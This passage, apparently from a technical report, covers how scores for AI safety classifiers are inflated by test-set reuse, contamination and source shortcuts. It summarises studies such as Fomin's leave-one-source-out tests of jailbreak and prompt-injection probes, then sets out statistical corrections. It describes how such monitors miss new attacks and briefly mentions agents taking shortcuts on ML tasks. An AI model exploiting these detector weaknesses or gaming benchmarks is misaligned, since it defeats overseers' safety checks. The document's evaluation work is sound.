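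These examples use accuracy over all items, but a safety tool's recall depends only on the harmful ones. With 100 harmful prompts and a true recall of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the best of 30 independent versions would score about 79%.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the inflation directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 configurations of a model, then compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on a separate validation set. The difference between the two test scores estimates the inflation. The average differences across the eight models tested on each benchmark were as follows.

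| Benchmark | Examples available before splitting | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (language) | 2,767 | 1.8 points |
| MNIST-1D (synthetic signals) | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| MRPC (language) | 4,076 | 1.3 |
| CoLA (language) | 9,594 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 |

The inflation generally shrinks as the dataset grows, as the formula predicts. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, it was smaller than the variation from rerunning the experiment with different data splits and settings. The inflation is still worth correcting because selection on the test set only raises scores, while rerunning can move them either way.

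Besides inflating scores, selection can lead a developer to choose a worse model. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that this did not happen in about 60% of the searches it analysed.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The formula for the best of k assumes that the developer could have listed all the versions in advance. A developer who uses each score to design the next version can overfit much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe such an attack in *The Ladder*. Suppose an attacker submits 500 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no items, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept set is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By the normal approximation, the combined answers score about 71%, while the best single set scores about 57%. On new items, both would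 score 50%.

Ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

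### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits how much a developer learns about the held-out set. The developer never sees the set and can only submit classifiers to the algorithm. For each one, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the classifier's accuracy on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
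3. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A developer whose classifiers do not overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out set, so the set stays useful. In the simulation with meaningless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy until the budget runs out, however the developer chooses the classifiers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that 100 questions, with a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, require about 5.5 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues got a good result in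 their simulation using much less noise than the proof requires. The guarantee therefore does not cover that result, which is evidence about only one case.

Thresholdout also needs a change to suit a large guard classifier. A model that has memorised its training data scores near 100% on it, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. The proof holds for any other first estimate in place of the training accuracy, so a developer could use a cross-validated score or the score on a separate development set.

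### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants want to know whether they have beaten their own best score. The algorithm keeps the lowest error rate so far and handles each new submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden test labels.
2. If this is lower than the best so far by more than a set margin, it publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
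3. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

An entrant therefore cannot learn from small random changes in the score, as the majority-vote attack requires. The guarantee covers only the best score so far. The error in that score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. With 10,000 items and 100 submissions, the bound allows an error of about 15 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin.

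A second version of the Ladder automatically sets the margin to s/√n, where s is now the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences in error between the new submission and the previous best. If two classifiers differ on 4% of 500 items, the new one must improve by about 0.9 percentage points before its score appears. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version's error was no larger than the error from picking the best of the random answers. When Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the ranking was almost the same as the original.

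The Ladder offers less protection when one entrant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with five teams working on one classifier should therefore send all their submissions through a single Ladder.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Theory shows how badly reusing a test set could inflate scores. To measure how much reuse inflates them in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

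Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues divided the fall in accuracy into three parts: inflation from adapting models to the old test set, the difference in difficulty between old and new images, and random sampling error. Sampling error was at most about 1 point. To separate the other two, they compared older and newer models. Researchers had developed the newer models with more years of feedback from the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should have made their gains smaller on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 points for CIFAR-10. This is strong evidence against overfitting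 that grows over time, but it cannot rule out a constant inflation common to all models.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Workers had built ImageNet by selecting candidate images that matched a label, and an image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets of correctly labelled images from one pool of candidates, each with a different selection frequency. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set matched to the original, 3.2 points lower on a set with a higher selection frequency, and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest.

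Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noisy measurements had made the matched set harder than the original. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from only about ten workers. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor matches. When eight of ten workers selected an image, that estimate was therefore more likely to be too high for a new candidate than for an ImageNet image. Matching the two sets on these estimates gave the new set lower true selection frequencies.

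Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had put the new images 2 points higher. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The remainder could come from adaptive overfitting or from other differences between the images, and the study could not separate the two. By this estimate, attributing the full drop to test-set reuse would overstate the effect of reuse at least threefold.

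### Evidence from Kaggle

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching. The organisers split each test set, usually at random, into a public part, which they use to score entrants during the competition, and a private part, which they use to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

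"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" found little adaptive overfitting in Kaggle competitions, one of which had received more than 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within 2 points and about as often negative as positive. Among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit, the differences were larger than chance alone would explain in some competitions but typically below 1 point.

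Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They caution that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

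### Why rankings survived when scores fell

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how scores can fall while rankings stay the same. Each model has a skill a, and the difficulty of test items has mean μ and variance σ². The model's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((a − μ)/√(1 + σ²))

Harder items raise μ, which lowers every model's score but leaves the order unchanged. If the variance stays the same, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every model. A shift that takes one model from 83% to 72% would take another from 60% to 45% and a third from 95% to 90%. Better models lose fewer points, which fits the slopes above 1.

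*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that shared mistakes also protect rankings from adaptive overfitting. When models make mostly the same errors, luck in the choice of test items raises or lowers all their scores together. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, that researchers who act only on clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

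A ranking can also stay the same because every model's score is inflated by a similar amount. When Fregonara and colleagues chose settings on the test set for every model, the best model stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. When they did this for one model but not its competitors, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor. A company makes the same unfair comparison when it tunes its own guard on a benchmark and compares its score with published scores for other guards.

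Someone choosing between two classifiers may therefore be able to rely on how an old benchmark ranks them, but an operator who needs to know whether recall is above 80% cannot rely on the benchmark's scores.

### Leaked items and familiar tasks in language models

ImageNet models learned from a fixed training set, so researchers could be fairly sure that it did not contain the test images. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, which often includes benchmarks and discussions of them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of shortcuts that AI agents take in machine-learning tasks, notes that a search for matching text can miss paraphrased test items. Models can also learn test content from datasets derived from the benchmark.

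Developers can search their own training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. They compared full task descriptions because a summary could have hidden an overlap. Outsiders usually cannot run such a check because most companies do not publish their training data.

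The alternative is to write new items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on features such as the number of solution steps and the share of people who could solve them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models lost little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

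The strongest models lost only a few points, which suggests that the new problems were not much harder. This is not proof, because a model that is right 95% of the time would lose few points even on somewhat harder problems.

Testing a model on new school mathematics problems cannot show how much it gained from practising that kind of problem. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) therefore gave every model the same additional training on the test task before comparing them. Newer models had scored higher than older ones that used similar amounts of computation, but most of this advantage disappeared after the extra training. The method makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not predict how well a safety classifier will handle unfamiliar requests.

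*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the incentives behind this kind of training. In their model, a developer who knows exactly which tasks a benchmark covers has no reason to improve on any others. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private collection, the developer does better by improving broadly. But each published result reveals some of the tasks. Their upper bound on the resulting harm is proportional to m/(m + N), where N is the number of possible tasks and m is the number drawn so far. If an evaluator draws 50 tasks per round and 1,000 are possible, this ratio is about 5% after one round and 50% after 20. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. The numbers depend on simplified assumptions, but the model gives a reason to keep replacing the tasks in a private benchmark.

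### What carries over to safety benchmarks

The formula for the best of k applies to any test set, including one for a safety tool. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle apply less well to safety tools, for several reasons.

Safety test sets are often far smaller than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest, and their effective size can be smaller still. For example, a set of 4,000 prompts built from seven jailbreak templates resembles the competition with brain recordings from seven people. The number of templates is a better guide to the set's reliability than the number of prompts.

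Most safety classifiers also sort inputs into only two classes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when a task has many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it was a favourable case.

Contamination is probably a greater danger in safety test sets than in image benchmarks, because developers use public collections of harmful prompts for both training and testing. The duplicates that Shire and Kim removed came from one such collection.

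The size of a drop in score can help identify its cause. Picking the best of 1,000 independent versions of a classifier on 500 items would inflate an accuracy of 90% by about 4 points, so selection alone is a very unlikely explanation for the 57-point gap between Qwen3Guard-8B's scores on public and novel prompts. Contamination, training for the test task or harder prompts must account for most of a gap that large. Nobody can say how much each contributed without checking whether the novel prompts are harder.

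### A procedure for the correction

The developer should log every use of the test set from the start, including the version tested, the score and any decision that followed. Discarded versions count towards k, as do different thresholds, prompts and training checkpoints. Without a log, the developer can estimate low and high values for k and calculate the inflation for each.

Suppose a developer chose a guard from 60 versions by its score on 400 harmful prompts, and its reported recall on those prompts is 85%. On average, two versions disagree on 6% of the prompts. For 60 versions, m_k is 2.32, so the inflation is 2.32 × √(0.06/800), or 2.0 points, and the corrected recall is 83%. This correction is reasonable if the developer tried settings from a fixed list. If the developer made each change in response to earlier errors on the same prompts, the true inflation could be much larger, and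 measuring it requires new data.

A sealed test set avoids the need for this correction. The developer puts it aside before building the model and scores only the final version on it. With 400 harmful prompts and a recall of 85%, the 95% interval is about 3.5 points either way. Once the result leads to a change in the model, the set is no longer sealed. A sealed set drawn from public data can still be contaminated, so it should contain only unpublished items.

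When the only available score comes from an old public benchmark, the evaluator can write matched new items, using the same kinds of sources and the same instructions for writers and labellers. The evaluator then mixes old and new items and asks raters to judge their difficulty without knowing which are which. The ImageNet dispute shows that the ratings used to select new items cannot also be used to show that the two sets match. A second group of raters has to check this, preferably with many ratings per item.

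Another check is to test models that cannot have been trained on the old benchmark, such as those whose training data predates its publication and that nobody has since tuned on it. If these models also score lower on the new items, the new items are probably harder.

For example, suppose a guard scores 92% on the old items and 80% on the new ones, while a reference model without access to the old items falls from 80% to 75%. Stronger models lose fewer points to the same increase in difficulty, so subtracting the reference model's 5 points from the guard's 12 would remove too much and leave only 7. On the scale of Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the reference model fell by 0.167, and the same fall would take the guard from 92% to 89%. The remaining 9 points, from 89% to 80%, are a better estimate of what the guard gained from contamination and reuse of the test set. They already include the inflation from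 picking the best version, so the evaluator should not subtract that separately.

Small sets make this estimate imprecise. At an accuracy of about 90%, an evaluator needs roughly 1,700 items in each set to measure the difference between old and new scores to within 2 points. With 500 in each, the margin is 3.7 points, so an observed difference of 3 points could be due to chance.

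## Testing on whole data sources left out of training

Neither matched new items nor grouped folds can show how a tool will handle data from an unfamiliar source. Developers of safety classifiers usually combine public datasets, and many of these contain only one class. For example, a dataset of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, is all harmful, while an archive of office emails is all harmless. A classifier can label every example in such datasets correctly by recognising the dataset from its formatting, length or vocabulary. This shortcut also works on a random test split, because every test example comes from a dataset that the classifier saw in training. It fails when the classifier is given another company's emails or an attack in an unfamiliar format.

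### A shortcut in hip X-rays

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model on hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Its AUROC was 0.78 on a held-out quarter of the images. Similar models could identify the scanner from the image, with an AUROC of 1.00, and tell whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority, with an AUROC of 0.79. Such details are strong predictors of fracture. A model that used only hospital records reached an AUROC of 0.89.

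To find out what the fracture model relied on, the researchers built smaller test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about 200 without. In each successive set, they matched the X-rays without fractures to the fracture cases on more variables.

| Variables matched | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
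| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model lost 93% of its original margin above chance. It scored 0.77 on a smaller test set chosen at random, so the smaller size did not cause the drop. Part of the drop to 0.67 may be acceptable, because a patient's recent fall is a real reason to suspect a fracture. The drop from 0.67 to 0.52 is more worrying, because scanners and ordering habits differ between hospitals.

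Some models pass this test. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated it on another team's hip-fracture model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

Matching works only if someone has recorded the variables behind the shortcut. Safety datasets rarely include them, but a developer can leave out a whole source without knowing how it differs from the others.

### The procedure

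Leave-one-source-out testing has six steps:

1. Divide the data by source, and merge sources that share an origin.
2. Set one source aside.
3. Build the tool on the remaining sources, repeating every choice, including the layer, the penalty and the threshold.
4. Score the tool on the source set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other source, and report each result as well as a summary.
6. Build the final tool on all the sources.

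Medical researchers call this method internal-external cross-validation and use hospitals, regions or studies as the sources. Collins and colleagues prefer it to splitting the regions once into a development set and a test set, because it uses all the data for development and tests the model many times. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the example of heart-failure models tested this way on 871,687 patients from 225 general practices in England.

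de Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021), in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*, warn against simply averaging the results. Some of the variation between sources is chance and some is real, and a random-effects meta-analysis can separate the two. It also gives a prediction interval for the performance at one new source.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, checked whether the method forecasts performance correctly. Using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, they treated each source in turn as a new hospital, estimated performance there from the other four sources in two ways, and compared both estimates with the AUROC at the held-out source.

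| Model | Average error, random folds | Average error, sources left out | Typical error, random folds | Typical error, sources left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.11 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Transformer | +0.04 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | +0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Boosted trees | +0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A positive average error means the estimate was too high, and the typical error is the root mean square. Leaving out whole sources removed nearly all of the overestimation, but a single estimate for the residual network could still easily be wrong by 0.14. Like ordinary cross-validation, the method can also give estimates that are too low, especially when there are few sources.

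### Fomin's test of probes for harmful prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to activation probes that detect jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, prompt injections and attempts to extract secret information. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17 sources. Six contained only harmful prompts, five contained only harmless prompts and six contained both. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

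The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official held-out splits that six of the datasets provide. With sources left out, it was 0.912. On the scale used for medical models, the relative change is

(0.912 − 0.996) / (0.996 − 0.5) = −0.17

so the probe lost 17% of its margin above chance. Two of the other three language models lost about twice as much.

| Language model | Cross-validation AUROC | AUROC with sources left out | Relative loss |
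|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 16% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 31% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 34% |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUROC, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9.

Recall probably falls much more than AUROC. Under the normal model, a fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 cuts recall at 1% false positives from 92% to 34%. Fomin measured recall at a stricter threshold, one that flagged 0.4% of prompts in the all-harmless datasets. With sources left out, the probe caught between 12% and 46% of attacks, depending on their type. The normal model predicts 23% at that threshold, so its conversion from AUROC to recall is about right here.

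The loss also varied widely between datasets. For the six with official splits, accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 was as follows.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy on held-out split | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
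| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron consists of ordinary office emails, so its accuracy gap is a rise in false positives from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, and Deepset's held-out split has only 116 prompts, so the gap for Deepset could be due to chance.

Recall varied widely even between datasets of similar attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was left out of training. Recall also depended on the language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, recall was 98.9% for the Llama probe and 0% for the smallest Qwen probe.

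### Evidence of shortcuts in the probes

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the activations that the main probe used, and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. The probes could therefore have used the source as a shortcut, but these results don't show whether they did.

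A second measure, coefficient retention, looks at the probe itself. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. Then

r_j = the minimum over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means the weight depends on one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changes sign. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 44% for Gemma. The Llama share depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

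Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe lowered its average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Retention is therefore useful for deciding which features to distrust when explaining a decision, but it does not explain the gap, and Fomin does not claim that it does.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. Performance should have improved if the removed directions had carried only shortcuts. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify harm, which makes the shortcuts hard to remove.

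This was one of seven fixes that Fomin tried, none of which closed much of the gap. Training the probe to hide the dataset's identity improved performance on left-out datasets by 0.4 points, though the effect varied widely between datasets. Two ways of weighting examples by dataset size lowered performance by 0.5 and 1.0 points, and balancing the types of attack lowered it by 0.8. Balancing the classes made no difference. Setting the shortcut features to zero in the Gemma probe helped most, with a gain of 0.7 points. More thorough tuning might achieve more, but a developer who applies one of these fixes should still remeasure how much performance drops on left-out datasets.

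### What the pooled AUROC measures

The figure of 0.912 pools the scores from 17 probes, each trained with a different source left out. Like any pooled AUROC, it can be wrong if some probes give higher scores overall than others. The risk is large here because the dataset sizes imply that different probes scored the two prompts in about 98% of the pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt.

*Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* traces one such difference to the class balance of the training data. In Fomin's data, leaving out Mosscap lowers the harmful share of the training set from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Enron raises it to 52%. A probe that follows the base rate would give lower scores to Mosscap's attacks and higher scores to Enron's harmless emails, which lowers the pooled AUROC. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports an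 extreme case in which a dummy model that returned only the negative of the average training label had a perfect AUROC of 1 on random data. Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this effect, but the probes' scores may still differ for other reasons.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a follow-up with 29 datasets, gives some idea of how much pooling distorts the AUROC. It compared the pooled AUROC on seven mixed datasets with the average of their separate AUROCs. The pooled figure was close to the average for a linear probe (0.796 and 0.814) but well below it for a more complex probe (0.810 and 0.918). Pooling therefore probably explains little of the gap for linear probes, though it could explain much of it for other kinds.

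Eleven of the 17 sources contain only one class, so AUROC can't be calculated for each of them separately. On the six mixed sources, the Llama probe's separate AUROCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. For five of these six, excluding one that was 95% harmful, Fomin also compared accuracy in cross-validation with accuracy when sources were left out, and found an average gap of 12.5 points. Single-class datasets therefore don't explain all of the loss.

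A developer should report recall for each all-harmful source and the false-positive rate for each all-harmless source, using one threshold set without data from the source being tested. *Gate AI* (2026) likewise applies a single threshold to all 16 benchmarks. Choosing a separate threshold for each source would hide how much the best threshold varies between sources, which in Fomin's data was from 0.01 to 0.73. The developer should also report the result for the worst source separately, because an average can conceal it. In the follow-up, the linear probe flagged 99.6% of the harmless conversations in one left-out dataset.

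The 95% interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, is too narrow for predicting performance on an eighteenth source. Its width reflects the number of prompts, but the uncertainty about a new source depends much more on how the 17 sources differ.

The true gap may be larger than reported, for two reasons. First, for the three models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the left-out datasets, which inflates those results somewhat. This choice can matter a lot, since the settings tested on Llama gave average accuracies from 71.6% to 82.3%. Nested cross-validation with whole sources as the folds would avoid this inflation. Second, the audit of duplicates found that 10.5% were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless. Leaving out one dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others, so a developer should delete the copies first.

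### Choosing the sources

Sources should differ from each other in the way that the next deployment will differ from them. A source might be a dataset, a customer, a language or a family of attacks. Sources that share a template or an origin should count as one. Fomin merged the datasets Gandalf and Mosscap because both use the same instructions to protect the same secret password. If they had stayed separate, a probe tested on one would have been trained on the other.

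Even sources with different origins can be too similar for leaving out just one to show how a classifier handles new data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when each was left out alone. For jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point. An operator who expects a new kind of harmful request should use the lower figure.

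The test also needs harmless data from sources left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on attack families left out of training, with no false positives, but the researchers split their harmless prompts at random between training and testing. A detector that had learned to recognise harmless prompts from those sources and flagged everything else would have scored just as well.

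A better solution is to build sources that contain both classes in the same format. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did this for detectors that screen the output of an AI agent's tools. Liu took tasks from an existing benchmark and replayed the correct tool calls without a language model to produce harmless outputs. Liu then inserted attacks into the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled every output that changed as harmful. This gave 585 harmless and 432 harmful outputs from the same tasks, so a detector cannot infer the label by recognising the source, and AUROC can be calculated on this source alone.

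### From left-out sources to real use

Leave-one-source-out testing suits a tool that will be used on data from new sources. If several companies pool their data to build a classifier for their own use, ordinary cross-validation may better estimate how well it will perform. Leinonen and colleagues make this point about hospitals that develop a model together.

The available sources may be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that testing on left-out sources does not guarantee performance in settings missing from the dataset. Fomin adds that this method will underestimate the loss in performance if the datasets share methods, and could overestimate or underestimate it if they do not resemble real traffic. The method also does not test attackers who adapt. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting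 functional outcome* notes that developers usually run the test themselves, so it is not independent.

An evaluator who has only a random-split score for a probe can use Fomin's results to roughly estimate how far it would fall on new sources. An AUROC of 0.98 would fall to 0.90 if the probe lost 17% of its margin above chance (0.5), and to 0.82 if it lost 34%. These rates are borrowed from one study of public datasets, so any result measured on left-out sources should replace them. They already include the effect of near-duplicates within a source, so the evaluator should not subtract that separately.

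An operator with labelled examples from its own traffic can leave them out of training and use them as another test source. A few hundred harmless sessions are enough to reveal a false-positive rate like the 17.4% on Enron's emails, and they represent the intended users better than a public dataset does.

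## Predicting performance on the next source

Leave-one-source-out testing gives one score for each source tested, but an operator needs to predict the score on a new source. The average alone is a poor prediction because the new source may be at least as hard as the hardest one tested. Random-effects meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine studies, uses the scores to produce a forecast with a range.

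### The random-effects model

The model assumes that a tool has a different true AUROC on each source, and that these true values vary around an average. The measured AUROC also contains sampling error, because each test set is finite. The calculation uses the logit of each measured AUROC:

y_i = ln(AUROC_i / (1 − AUROC_i))

The model has two levels:

y_i ~ N(θ_i, s_i²)

θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here θ_i is the true logit AUROC on source i, s_i is the standard error of its measurement, and μ and τ² are the mean and variance of θ_i across sources. Testing more prompts from a source reduces s_i but not τ. If a paper gives only a 95% confidence interval from L to U, s_i is (logit U − logit L) / (2 × 1.96). *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) uses this conversion.

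AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its values often cluster near that limit, with a tail of lower values. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each. The AUROCs were often skewed across studies, and a logit transformation brought their distribution much closer to normal.

The estimate of μ is a weighted average with standard error SE:

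μ̂ = Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = 1/(s_i² + τ̂²)

SE = 1/√(Σ w_i)

Software usually estimates τ² by restricted maximum likelihood. The result is roughly the variance of the y_i minus the average s_i², or zero if that is negative. When τ² is much larger than the sampling errors, all sources get nearly equal weight, so a dataset of 50,000 prompts counts for little more than one of 500.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

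A confidence interval for μ describes how well the data locate the average. A prediction interval describes where the true performance on one new source is likely to fall. With k sources, the usual 95% intervals are

confidence interval = μ̂ ± t(k−1) × √q × SE, where q = Σ w_i (y_i − μ̂)² / (k − 1)

prediction interval = μ̂ ± t(k−2) × √(τ̂² + SE²)

where t(m) is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with m degrees of freedom. The prediction interval adds two variances because the new source differs from the average by an unknown amount, and the estimate of the average is itself uncertain.

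*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows that the confidence interval around an average may not reveal how much results vary between trials. The paper compares two sets of trials: eight real ones with no detectable variation between them, and 80 artificial ones with widely varying results. Both sets gave the same average and standard error, and therefore the same confidence interval, because the larger number of trials offset the larger variation.

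Large medical datasets show the same contrast. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) tested QRISK2, a model that predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke, in 364 British general practices. The average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88.

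### A worked example

Suppose a developer leaves out each of five sources in turn and gets AUROCs of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.72. Their logits are 3.48, 2.59, 2.20, 1.66 and 0.94, with a mean of 2.17 and a standard deviation of 0.954.

The example ignores sampling error within sources to keep the arithmetic simple. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.25 on the logit scale. This gives a sampling variance of 0.06, which is small compared with the variance of 0.91 between these sources. Without sampling error, τ̂ is the standard deviation, 0.954, and SE is 0.954/√5, or 0.427. The prediction interval can then use k − 1 degrees of freedom instead of k − 2. Higgins and colleagues explain that k − 2 is a compromise for the usual case, in which the true values are not observed directly. For four degrees of freedom, t is 2.776.

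| Quantity | Logit scale | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.17 | 0.90 |
| Confidence interval | 2.17 ± 2.776 × 0.427 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Prediction interval | 2.17 ± 2.776 × √(0.911 + 0.182) | 0.33 to 0.99 |

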